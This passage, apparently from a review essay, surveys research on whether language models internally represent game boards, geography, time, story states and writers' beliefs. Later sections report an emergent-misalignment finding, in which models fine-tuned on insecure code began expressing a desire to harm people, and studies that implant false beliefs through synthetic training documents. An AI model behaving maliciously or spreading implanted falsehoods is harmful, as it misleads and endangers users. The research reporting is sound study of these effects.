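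Their alternative tests compare whole continuations. A model should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same situation, and different continuations after two that lead to different situations. They trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, which specify a start, a destination and a series of turns. In the model trained on shortest routes, the most likely next turn was almost always legal, a probe could identify the current intersection 91% of the time, and 97% of the routes it produced were the shortest possible. But when two routes led to the same place, its score for treating them alike was only 0.10 out of 1. Replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones reduced the share of its routes that were valid from 99% to 69%.

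A model trained on random journeys did much better, scoring 0.50, and handled most detours. But the map the researchers reconstructed from its routes still contained streets with impossible orientations and streets that would have to pass over others. Part of the problem was too little training. Teoh and colleagues trained a standard transformer on the same random journeys for six passes through the data instead of one. It scored 0.65, and 85% of its routes survived random detours on three-quarters of turns, up from 74%. Also training the transformer to predict its own next state raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%.

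The same contrast between random and purposeful data appeared in Othello. By Vafa and colleagues' measures, the network trained on random games did well, but a version that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games usually treated different openings differently even when they led to the same board. Random games reach many positions by many routes, so tracking the board helps a model predict the next move. Experts play a much narrower range of games, and a model can predict many of their moves from familiar sequences. It also has to predict which move a player will choose, which depends on more than the rules. Human writing is closer to championship games in both respects, so the success of the random-game network may not carry over to language models.

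### Orbits without gravity, boards without discs

If a network has learned how a domain works, it should be able to use that knowledge for new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. They found a different formula for each sample of solar systems, including one in which force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of the planet's mass. A comparison system that received the planets' true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law.

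Predicting an orbit doesn't require the concept of force, since Kepler described the orbits accurately before Newton explained them. The bad formulas therefore show that accurate prediction needn't lead to a deeper theory of what is being predicted, but not that the network failed to track where the planets were. The network also generalised badly when the researchers fine-tuned it on simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, and this is stronger evidence of such a failure.

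The Othello results in the same study bear more directly on whether a network tracks text or its cause. The researchers fine-tuned networks on small sets of arbitrary labels for boards and examined how each network labeled new transcripts. A network that relied on the board would give matching answers for two transcripts that led to the same board, and often different answers for different boards. Pretraining on Othello hardly changed the transformer's score for matching answers on the same board (0.70, compared with 0.71 without pretraining) and lowered its score for different answers on different boards from 0.84 to 0.62.

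The pretrained networks were especially likely to treat two different boards alike if the boards had the same legal next moves. A network fine-tuned to reproduce the whole board often produced one with discs in the wrong places but exactly the right legal moves. We would expect both results if the networks' states were organised around the next token.

But the transfer result is hard to reconcile with Nanda and colleagues' probe, which recovered nearly every disc. The networks may represent the full board, while fine-tuning draws mostly on the later layers, where next-step probabilities dominate, as they do in the grid walkers. If so, the two results are compatible, because the probe measures what information is available somewhere in the network and the transfer test measures what new learning uses most readily.

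### New rules, scrambled tokens

More recent work has mostly confirmed that networks encode the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and report that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways. In November 2026, Cao and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's total probability for illegal moves never exceeded about 7%, though it rose towards the end of the game. Linear probes on the network's internal states could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and could also distinguish three ways of breaking the rules, such as playing on an occupied square. Their evidence is correlational, since they haven't yet tested whether changing these states makes the network break a particular rule.

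In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on two versions of Othello at once. In one pair, the versions differed in what happens to trapped discs. A probe trained on one version could change the network's internal board in the other almost as effectively as a probe trained on that other version, so the network had not built two separate boards.

In another pair, the rules were the same, but the researchers scrambled which token stood for which square in the second version. The directions that encoded the two boards looked unrelated at first, with an average similarity of 0.03. After a single rotation at each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment.

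Scrambling the tokens is about as close as an Othello experiment can come to changing the text without changing the world it describes. It shows that the board's structure doesn't depend on particular tokens. But scrambling also preserves the relations among tokens, so if one token often follows another in the first version, their counterparts do so in the second. The shared structure could therefore reflect either the board or the abstract statistics of the moves.

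### A mistake in the transcript

In Othello, the moves so far determine the board, and the board, together with whose turn it is, determines which moves are legal from then on. Any model state that carries the board therefore also carries everything in the transcript that matters for future legal moves. Li and colleagues' interventions show that the network uses this information, but not whether the information is about the board or about the transcript.

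The game on the table and the game as recorded would differ only if the transcript were wrong. Suppose a player puts a disc on one square and the scorekeeper writes down another that would also have been legal. Othello-GPT would continue from the recorded move, and its state would match the position in the transcript but not the one on the table. That mismatch is an error if the state is about the discs on the table, but not if it is about the game as recorded.

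A computer generated the 20 million random training games, with no table or scorekeeper, so a transcript could never misreport a game. The network therefore could not do better by following the discs instead of the record, or the reverse.

Tokens in Mess3 can be misleading. When a predictor with no earlier evidence receives an A, there is a 15% chance that the source is in state 2 or 3. Even when it is, the correct belief state is still (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), because the tokens are the same. In Kiefer and Hohwy's terms, the predictor's inference is correct given its model, but it assigns the highest probability to the wrong cause.

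## Do language models represent places and times, or the words used for them?

Unlike an accurate Othello transcript, ordinary text often diverges from what it describes. Texts about Australia, for example, leave things out and sometimes contain errors. If a model's states matched the actual geography even where the texts were misleading, that would be good evidence that the states are about places. Most experiments so far have tested only whether the states match the geography at all.

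### A map inside Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, Meta's family of language models. They used the base versions, which had only been pretrained. They gave each model the names of 39,585 places, one at a time, such as "Los Angeles" or "Caspian Sea", and recorded its state at the last token of the name. They trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from these states. For places it hadn't seen, the probe on the largest model reached an R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

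The method also worked for time. R² was 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books, and 0.75 for the dates of newspaper headlines. The method did worse on places within New York City, most of which are obscure, with an R² of only 0.36. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models learn representations of the real world and not just superficial statistics. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) likewise took these maps to suggest something beyond statistical associations.

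Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a probe could produce a good map even if the model doesn't have one, because the probe could learn the geometry from its own training examples. Suppose a state records only which country a place is in. The probe can still learn each country's coordinates and put every place in the middle of its country.

Gurnee and Tegmark withheld one whole country at a time from the probe's training. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the target's true location than the target's own prediction. Withholding the country raised this error from 0.07 to 0.16, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself has a map, since groups of places that cross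 national borders could produce the same result.

They also found single neurons that track dates. When they set one of these neurons to different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book was written. This shows that the model uses the neuron to predict dates, but dates in a text are also tokens to predict, so the result doesn't settle whether the neuron represents times or the words for them.

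A similar claim had been tested earlier for colour. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared the similarities among models' states for 18 common colour words with the similarities among the colours as people see them. The models were related to today's chatbots but learned by filling in missing words or spotting replaced ones. The match was significant but modest. The best rank correlations for two of the models, BERT and ELECTRA, were 0.24 and 0.23 when the words appeared in matched sentences. Simple counts of neighbouring words reached 0.11 to 0.17, and fastText word vectors, which ignore context, reached 0.23.

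The match to the colours was also worse for words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", and better for words that describe many different kinds of thing. We would expect this if the models learned about colour mainly from sentences that use colour words descriptively, but also if their states tracked only how people use the words.

### What word vectors recover without a language model

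Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's test using static word vectors instead of a language model. A static word vector is a list of numbers computed from the words that occur near a given word in a corpus. A word has the same vector wherever it occurs, so "sharp" has one vector whether it describes a pain or a suit. Barenholtz usually represented a name by averaging the vectors of its words.

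With the same places, train-test split and kind of probe, static vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates. For year of death, they reached 0.42 to 0.57. The names of places farther east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and the names of places farther west had vectors closer to those of "UCLA" and "Purdue". A probe can combine such associations to estimate longitude, which partly explains the result for coordinates.

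The language models did considerably better. Llama-2, with 7 billion weights, reached an R² of 0.87 for places and 0.78 for the year of death, and the openly available Pythia, with 2.8 billion weights, reached 0.74 and 0.70. To see what this advantage consisted of, Barenholtz calculated that guessing the average coordinates of each place's country would give an R² of about 0.96. Using only the century in which someone died would give almost 1.00 for the year of death, because the dates span nearly 2,800 years. A high R² is therefore weak evidence that a model represents where a town lies within its country.

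Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated at 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude. For GloVe, one of the sets of static vectors, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.05. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for that place's country, the R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93. Llama-2's advantage was mostly in placing locations in the right country and people in the right century.

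Some of the remaining difference comes from ambiguous names, since an averaged word vector can't distinguish London in England from London in Ontario. Barenholtz therefore also tested static vectors for Wikipedia articles, each about a single place or person. The table compares results for the places and people that have an article vector.

| Source of the numbers | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Places: median error | Year of death: R² | Year of death: median error |
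|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia word vectors, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia's R² on places and Llama-2's on dates, and Barenholtz concludes that they close most of the gap. The median errors for places suggest a smaller effect. The article vectors close only about a fifth of the gap in median error between the word vectors and Llama-2, and Pythia's error is half that of the article vectors. A few very large mistakes strongly affect R², so two sets of vectors can have the same R² even though one locates most places much more accurately.

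Another of Barenholtz's results suggests that Llama-2's states contain more than country labels. He removed from the states everything a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the rest. The new probe ordered places within countries better than the original had, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. When he also removed what the static vectors could explain, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. The states therefore contain quite a lot of information about positions within countries, and most of it isn't in the static vectors. The original probe probably missed it because country membership was much more useful for predicting coordinates worldwide.

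The probe did poorly with every representation when tested on continents or historical periods outside its training data. When Barenholtz trained it on four continents and tested it on the fifth, it did worse than guessing the average, whichever vectors or states it used. When he withheld whole historical periods, it did slightly better than guessing the average with states from Llama-2 (R² of 0.19) and Pythia (0.11), but worse with word vectors.

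He found a similar pattern for emotions. Static vectors identified which of twelve emotions a story described 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing, even though the stories never named the emotion. Leaving a word out of a text doesn't remove the vocabulary that usually surrounds it, so a probe that succeeds on such stories may still be relying on word associations.

Barenholtz's result is that being able to read a property from a model's states doesn't, by itself, show whether the states represent the property or only the associations of the words. He doesn't conclude that language models lack models of the world. Each article vector is already tied to a particular place, whereas a language model has to work out the place from its name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which was the source of the places. The largest model he tested was Llama-2-7B, which is small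 by current standards. He also points out that his comparison doesn't address causal evidence, such as the interventions on Othello-GPT.

### Why the months form a circle

It may seem surprising that word associations contain maps and calendars. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how this happens. Their starting point is a table that shows, for every pair of words i and j, how much more often the two appear near each other than chance would predict:

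M(i, j) ≈ log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) ]

P(i, j) is the probability that the words appear together, and P(i) and P(j) measure how common each word is. Static vectors capture the strongest patterns in this table. For the months, the entries depend almost entirely on how far apart two months are, so January and March behave much like June and August. Karkada and colleagues prove that the strongest patterns in such a table are waves. Up to scale, the first two give month number m the coordinates

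( cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12) )

As m runs from 1 to 12, these points trace a circle, with December next to January. Historical years form a curve for similar reasons, and places form a rough map if words for nearby places appear together more often. The predicted shapes closely matched those in static vectors and in the states of language models.

The evidence so far favours the view that the states are about words. But when Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned two months together, the circle survived in vectors with a moderate number of dimensions. They explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year, which also affects many other words. Even if "December" and "January" never appeared in the same sentence, their vectors could still be close because both months appear with words for snow and holidays.

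The seasons help explain the word statistics, so the two are not competing explanations of the circle. The circle doesn't depend on any particular set of word pairs, and the time of year is what the many pairs have in common. This resembles Dretske's argument for distal content, in which several routes lead to the same thing. But the seasons affect the vectors only through the text, so a broad enough description of the word statistics would fit the circle equally well.

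### Setting capitals against word associations

Williams proposes an experiment to separate the two readings, using countries such as Australia, whose capital is probably not the city people mention with it most. Researchers could adjust the states at some layer so that the relations among them better match the real pairs of countries and capitals. Separately, they could adjust the states to better match the word associations, which would move "Australia" toward "Sydney". If the first adjustment helps the model more, the model probably relies on an intermediate step that tracks capitals. Weakening the match with capitals should then also harm the model more than weakening the match with the associations.

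Williams would measure whether the adjustment helps the model do what it was trained to do. For a model trained only to predict text, that means giving higher probabilities to likely next tokens. For a model whose fine-tuning rewarded accurate answers, it means answering more accurately.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) ran part of such an experiment on GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights. They had it complete sentences of the form "[place] is located in the country of". They used a probe for coordinates to move the model's state for the place toward or away from its true location. Moving states away from the true locations reduced next-word accuracy to nearly zero, while moving them toward the true locations increased it by only 0.18 percentage points.

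Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best performance, which would explain the tiny gain. The large loss is harder to interpret, because repeatedly pushing a state away from a target can damage it in ways unrelated to geography. In a separate experiment, where a classifier had to name the country, random changes made no difference, but Chen and colleagues report no such control for next-word prediction. In the classifier experiment, moving Tokyo's state toward Buenos Aires also raised the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered Japan's, though not by enough to change the classifier's answer.

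Williams identifies two further gaps. Chen and colleagues scored the model on whether it named the right country, although it had been trained only to predict text. They also adjusted how closely the model's states matched real geography without doing the same for word associations, so their results can't show which match the model relies on.

Even a complete version of the test would be limited by which word statistics researchers choose as the rival explanation. "Sydney" may be more strongly associated with "Australia" overall, but writers presumably put "Canberra" more often after the words "The capital of Australia is". An adjustment toward the real capitals would therefore also help a model that relied only on these longer patterns. The test can provide evidence against simple co-occurrence, but not against every pattern in text. Using a fact that nearly all texts get wrong wouldn't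 help with a pretrained model, since following the texts would then by definition be the more successful strategy.

Williams's test would require a way to edit a graded property to a chosen value, which Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) later developed in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*. Their edits to verb bias, the degree to which a verb favours one sentence structure over another, shifted which structures the models preferred. They also found that the same vectors contained signals the models did not use when producing text.

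*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on the positions of objects in a described scene. Editing the model's state along the directions for "above", "below" and "left" changed its answer as intended in all 100 cases for each direction, but the edit for "behind" worked in only 5. Overall, 74.3% of edits worked. The researchers edited the state at the final token, where the model is about to answer, so an edit may have made the word "above" more likely without changing any internal representation of the scene.

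Such directions may also have different effects in different contexts. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), pushing a model's states along one direction normally made it answer "yes", but after a long conversation it had the opposite effect on questions about chakras. A direction whose effect changes in this way probably doesn't represent one fixed thing.

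### The same feature in other languages and in images

The closest equivalent of perceptual constancy in a language model would be a state that responds to the same thing when it is described in different words or languages, or shown in pictures.

Researchers at Anthropic have found model states that are shared across languages. In 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* broke down the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of features, which are directions that each tend to become active for a particular subject. One feature became active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it, although the researchers had used only text to find the features. In 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used the same features for smallness and for opposites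 in all three languages, and separate features for the language of the answer.

These results make it implausible that the bridge feature is about the English words "Golden Gate Bridge". The input also varied during training, which Balthazar requires before constancy can be evidence about content. But his other objection applies here too, because all the successful cases may still share a complicated feature of the input. Words for "small" in different languages relate to the words around them in similar ways. In the Othello experiments with scrambled tokens, such similarities were enough to produce matching internal boards for two versions of the game. So a feature shared across languages could reflect an equally abstract pattern in text.

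Images are harder to explain this way because a photograph of a bridge doesn't consist of words, but a model trained on both images and text may simply learn which images go with which words. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined how this linking develops. They trained small models on transcripts of conversations with children that also contained notes about what was happening. Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so nothing in the input marked the two tokens for "book" as the same word.

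The models gave the spoken word "book" a higher probability after a note that mentioned a book than after a note that mentioned something else, and simple co-occurrence could not fully explain the difference. Some attention heads in the middle layers carried information from the object in the note to the point where the model predicted the spoken word. The effect also appeared when Wu and colleagues replaced the notes with images, encoded by a network that had never trained on text.

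Wu and colleagues regard this as the emergence of grounding. But by the argument Coelho Mollo and Millière make about the S-model, it connects one part of the input with another and doesn't yet explain why either part is about books. Images do at least link the model to books without relying on anyone's description of them.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which says that networks trained separately on different kinds of data converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Using captioned images, they checked whether the captions that a language model represented as most similar belonged to the images that a vision model represented as most similar. Better language models tended to match vision models more closely, although the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1.

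Fabian Gröger and colleagues re-examined this evidence in 2026 and found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores obtained after shuffling the pairs, and most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Networks trained on text and networks trained on images still had some of the same items as neighbours, but the distances between items did not match.

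Some of the vision models in Huh and colleagues' comparison, such as CLIP, learned from images with captions, so their agreement with language models could come partly from text. Others learned without captions, and where they still agree with language models, the agreement is some of the best evidence that the structure of a text-trained model's states comes from something beyond text. But some of the shared structure may come from people's interests rather than from the world apart from people, since people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about. And as with the maps of active and passive learners, training can preserve matching structures in two networks for different reasons.

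### Following a key through a story

A model can store a city's lasting location in its weights, but the location of a key in a story is new each time, so the model has to get it from the text. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, tested this with short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves up to four objects between containers. They measured whether a model gave a higher probability to a continuation in which the person takes the object from the right container than to one in which the person takes it from the wrong container.

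Random guessing would give 50%. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% for the smallest model, with 70 million weights, to 89.6% for the largest, with 12 billion. In a comparable test, 43 people averaged 79.3%, a level the models reached at about 410 million weights. Two models with about 70 billion weights were almost perfect. But the people had at most 40 seconds to read each story, while a model can look back at every word through attention.

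A model might do well by guessing that keys are usually in boxes. To rule this out, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with nonsense words such as "rint", or with things nobody could put in a drawer, such as a volcano or justice. The models assigned the nonsense stories probabilities at least 10¹⁷ times lower than the originals, but their accuracy stayed within three percentage points, so associations between particular objects and containers can't explain the models' accuracy.

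A simpler strategy might be enough to find the right container. In the example stories that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the right container always comes shortly after the last mention of the object, as in "moved the key from the blue basket to the modern box". A model could find that mention and copy the container that follows, without keeping track of the room. A more demanding story would move an object without mentioning it. If Mary picks up a football and walks into the kitchen, the football is in the kitchen too, though no sentence says so.

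Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, used stories of this kind and tried to read every object's location from the state of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B after each sentence. A linear probe was right only 42.0% of the time. Liu then trained a more elaborate decoder to identify where each person was and who held each object, and to learn how these changed from one sentence to the next. A fixed rule gave each carried object its carrier's location. This decoder was right 98.1% of the time, or 97.3% when it could use only the sentences up to that point.

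The higher figure shows that the model's states contain enough information to reconstruct the story, but not that the model reconstructs it, because the decoder supplied both the memory across sentences and the rule about carried objects. The lower figure is not strong evidence that the model loses track of the football. A transformer can still use the earlier sentences about who picked it up and where she went, so it may work out the location only when a later sentence depends on it.

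## Do language models represent the writers behind the text?

A text depends on its writer as well as on the facts. If a key is in a drawer, someone who wrongly thinks it is in a box will write that it is in the box, and someone who wants to mislead a burglar may write that it is in the shed. A model that tracked only the key's location would predict both texts badly. Next-token loss therefore rewards a model for tracking writers' beliefs and aims as well as their spelling habits.

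### An encyclopedia that contradicts itself

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested this idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe the propositions in set A, a third believe those in set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author, who lists ten propositions that they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small recurrent network to predict them, without labeling who wrote each one.

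A good reader can identify an author's type quickly. If the sets are equally large and don't overlap, an author who believes everything draws from A half the time, while an A-type author always does. After five propositions in a row from A, the odds that the author is A-type are 1 to (1/2)⁵, or 32 to 1. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the author's type 98% of the time. If each token is one proposition, no reader could do much better, because one in sixteen of the authors who believe everything will have drawn all five from a single set by chance.

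When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time, so the network used the information as well as carrying it. Facts played no part in generating the articles, so the network can't have been tracking facts instead of authors. But as with the match results, two descriptions fit the states equally well: "the author is A-type" and "more propositions from A are coming".

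Andreas thinks real text has a similar structure, with more steps. A writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and produces words that carry it out:

beliefs and desires → intention → text

He claims that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial versions of these states, and that the inferred states affect what the models write next. His example is a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, but to continue the text plausibly, a model has to predict what else someone who did would believe.

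Product reviews can help test whether a model represents the writer or the product, because reviewers often disagree about the same product. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single neuron predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, and fixing its value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. A neuron that tracked only a product's quality could not have predicted both ratings when two reviewers disagreed. The neuron may still have tracked the tone of the text rather than the reviewer's opinion. The two would differ in a review by someone paid to praise a product they dislike.

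Another of Andreas's cases is weaker evidence about writers. Belinda Li and colleagues found that language models encoded whether a beaker in a laboratory protocol was full or empty, and that editing this encoding changed the next instruction the models generated. When the encoding was edited to mark a beaker as empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour from it. Andreas counts this as a representation of belief. But whoever wrote the protocol presumably knew what was in the beaker, so the encoding could just as well represent the beaker itself as the writer's belief about it.

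Questions that people commonly get wrong are better for separating what a model represents about the world from what it represents about the writer. Stephanie Lin and colleagues collected questions whose most frequent answer on the internet is false. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the model's answers were truthful. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave any information about the questions. So for about a fifth of the questions, the model could answer truthfully but did so only when the prompt described a suitable writer.

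A model can sometimes distinguish what a person believes from what is true within one text. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, the model had Pat predict that the ball and the leaf would fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, and then added that this was wrong. OpenAI had already fine-tuned this version to follow instructions, so the example doesn't show what pretraining alone produces.

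### Simulators and personas

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) takes up an idea from a 2022 online essay that a language model is a simulator which can produce any number of characters but isn't itself any of them. A chatbot's prompt describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as such a character probably would. The model maintains a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far and narrows it as the conversation goes on, rather than choosing one character in advance.

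In a game of twenty questions, a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then questions it. At the end the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers, but if the user regenerates that last reply, it may name a different object that also fits. A person who had thought of a teapot at the start would name it both times.

Their framework also covers some false answers. Suppose a model that finished training before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup tells a user that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues describe this as playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018. As in the example of Poland's capital, the state behind the answer is correct if it is about what such a person would have believed, and wrong if it is about the current champions.

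Shanahan and colleagues offer all this as a vocabulary for describing behaviour, and deliberately take no position on whether the characters are explicitly represented inside the model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, go further. They argue that a model learns to simulate many "personas" during pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly refines its model of one of them, the Assistant. According to *The Persona Selection Model*, each training example acts as evidence about what the Assistant is like. In symbols, for an input x and a response y:

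P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) × P(y | x, persona)

This explains the surprising experimental finding that models fine-tuned to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests also began to express a desire to harm people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Assistant starts with a 1% probability of being malicious, and that a malicious programmer would insert a hidden flaw half the time and a decent programmer 1% of the time. A single flawed program then raises the probability of malice to about 34%. But if the user had asked for insecure code, a decent programmer would have written it too, and the probability would hardly change. Models do behave much better when the training prompts ask for the insecure code.

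Another result separates the writer from the facts more clearly. Researchers fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then sometimes answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying, for example, that the United States has 38 states. The bird names contain no information about the number of states, but they are evidence of when the writer lived, and the model's answer changed to fit that period. The answer was correct for the 1880s, so the model also needed some knowledge of American history to give it.

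Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside models. One study found a direction in fine-tuned models that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same direction already exists in the pretrained versions, where it seems to represent helpful, professional types of people. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence may be biased, because researchers may find states left over from pretraining easier to interpret than states that fine-tuning creates. They also leave open how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant's character explains.

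A persona isn't quite a writer in the causal chain that produced the training text, though. The Assistant, for example, wrote none of that text before developers invented the character. A state that represents the Assistant is more like one that represents a detective in a novel. Pretraining could have selected for an ability to model whoever is writing or speaking, and representing the Assistant would be a new use of that ability.

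### The belief behind a reaction

If a model represents writers, training it on one kind of text that a belief leads people to write should also affect how it produces other kinds that the belief leads to. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested this with a theory from cognitive behavioural therapy. In this theory, a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes a person's immediate thoughts, what they notice and remember, how they explain events and how they cope.

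Researchers fine-tuned ten models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus, all written from one of six core beliefs. The reactions rarely mentioned the belief itself. The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire with six answers per question, one for each belief. On kinds of question that the training hadn't covered, the models chose the answer that fitted the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before, up from about 17%. Training on neutral reactions didn't have this effect. For three of the models, the researchers also added a single direction to the states of the version that hadn't been fine-tuned. This shifted its answers at most 30% to 60% as far as fine-tuning did.

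The effect extended to unrelated tasks. Models trained on the reactions of people who felt incapable chose "I don't know" on factual questions about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. The comparison used only questions that both groups answered correctly when "I don't know" wasn't an option, and the training had barely changed the models' knowledge.

This is good evidence that the models had learned something more general than a way of reacting to late buses, but it is less clear that they had learned a belief belonging to a particular person. When Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences as the thoughts of someone called Sam, the models' judgements about themselves and about Jordan, who never appeared in training, changed almost as much as their judgements about Sam. In one model, most of the shift came from a general preference for certain replies,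 largely regardless of the situation in the question. All ten models had already received instruction training, so the study shows how fine-tuning can use a model's representation of writers, but it is only indirect evidence that pretraining produced that representation.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, studied small transformers trained from scratch on sequences that two artificial agents produced together. Each agent had hidden states and responded to the other's last move. A linear probe recovered a separate belief state for each agent almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to the correct predictions for the new combination. Such edits did not work as well for some other processes.

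Describing each agent separately takes far fewer numbers than describing them all jointly, as with the independent parts in Shai and colleagues' source. Five agents in a game of telephone need 40 numbers instead of 59,048, and the networks' states stayed close to the smaller figure. But when the researchers hid the moves of one of two agents, the beliefs about them became entangled, and an ideal predictor needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. Ordinary text also leaves out a lot, since an article rarely includes everything its writer read and heard beforehand.

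Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that *any* sequence of paired outputs can be described as the work of two agents responding to each other. They had built real agents into their data, but finding the same separation in a model of ordinary text would not by itself show that the model represents people. The separation might only be a convenient way to divide up the statistics.

### Learning more from some sources than others

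A reader who wants to learn about the world should trust some writers more than others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, asked whether ordinary training can produce this habit. They fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on statements that a meaningless alias stood for a famous person, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings that served as source names. The training data also included questions about the aliases, with answers that always agreed with the first source's statements and never with the second's.

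In a second stage, the model saw new statements from both sources, with no questions to show which were right. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better when the reliable source had introduced them. It had learned to predict the wording of both sources' statements equally well, so the difference was in how much it used what each source said.

The effect was small, and on one test the model learned more from a source it had never seen than from the reliable one, a result Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain. A more basic problem is that a source counted as reliable if its statements helped to predict other text in the same collection. The experiment therefore could not distinguish a truthful source from one that merely agreed with the rest of the data. If most writers shared a mistake, a source that repeated it would count as reliable.

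Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, deliberately created shared mistakes of this kind. One false claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, to predict these documents along with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

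The trained models also used the false temperature when they wrote software for an oven, and it influenced their estimates of a bakery's maintenance costs. They mostly kept to the claim when told that someone had just trained them on something false, and when another model argued against it over four turns. Asserting the claim only in the prompt also affected what the models did, but they often abandoned it under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to train models to accept such assertions more deeply. This worked better than a prompt alone, but the models still gave way more easily when challenged than models trained on documents about the claim.

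This difference makes sense if models distinguish what one speaker asserts from what many writers take for granted, since a prompt looks like one speaker and 40,000 documents look like thousands of people who agree. This would also explain why claims that contradict basic science were harder to implant, because so much other text depends on the truth. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

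The experiments show that text alone can change how a model handles a subject across many tasks, even when the subject itself hasn't changed. However, they don't show that the models represent many writers and infer the fact from their agreement. Training might instead have strengthened whatever the documents had in common.

### Truth, common opinion and what this writer would say

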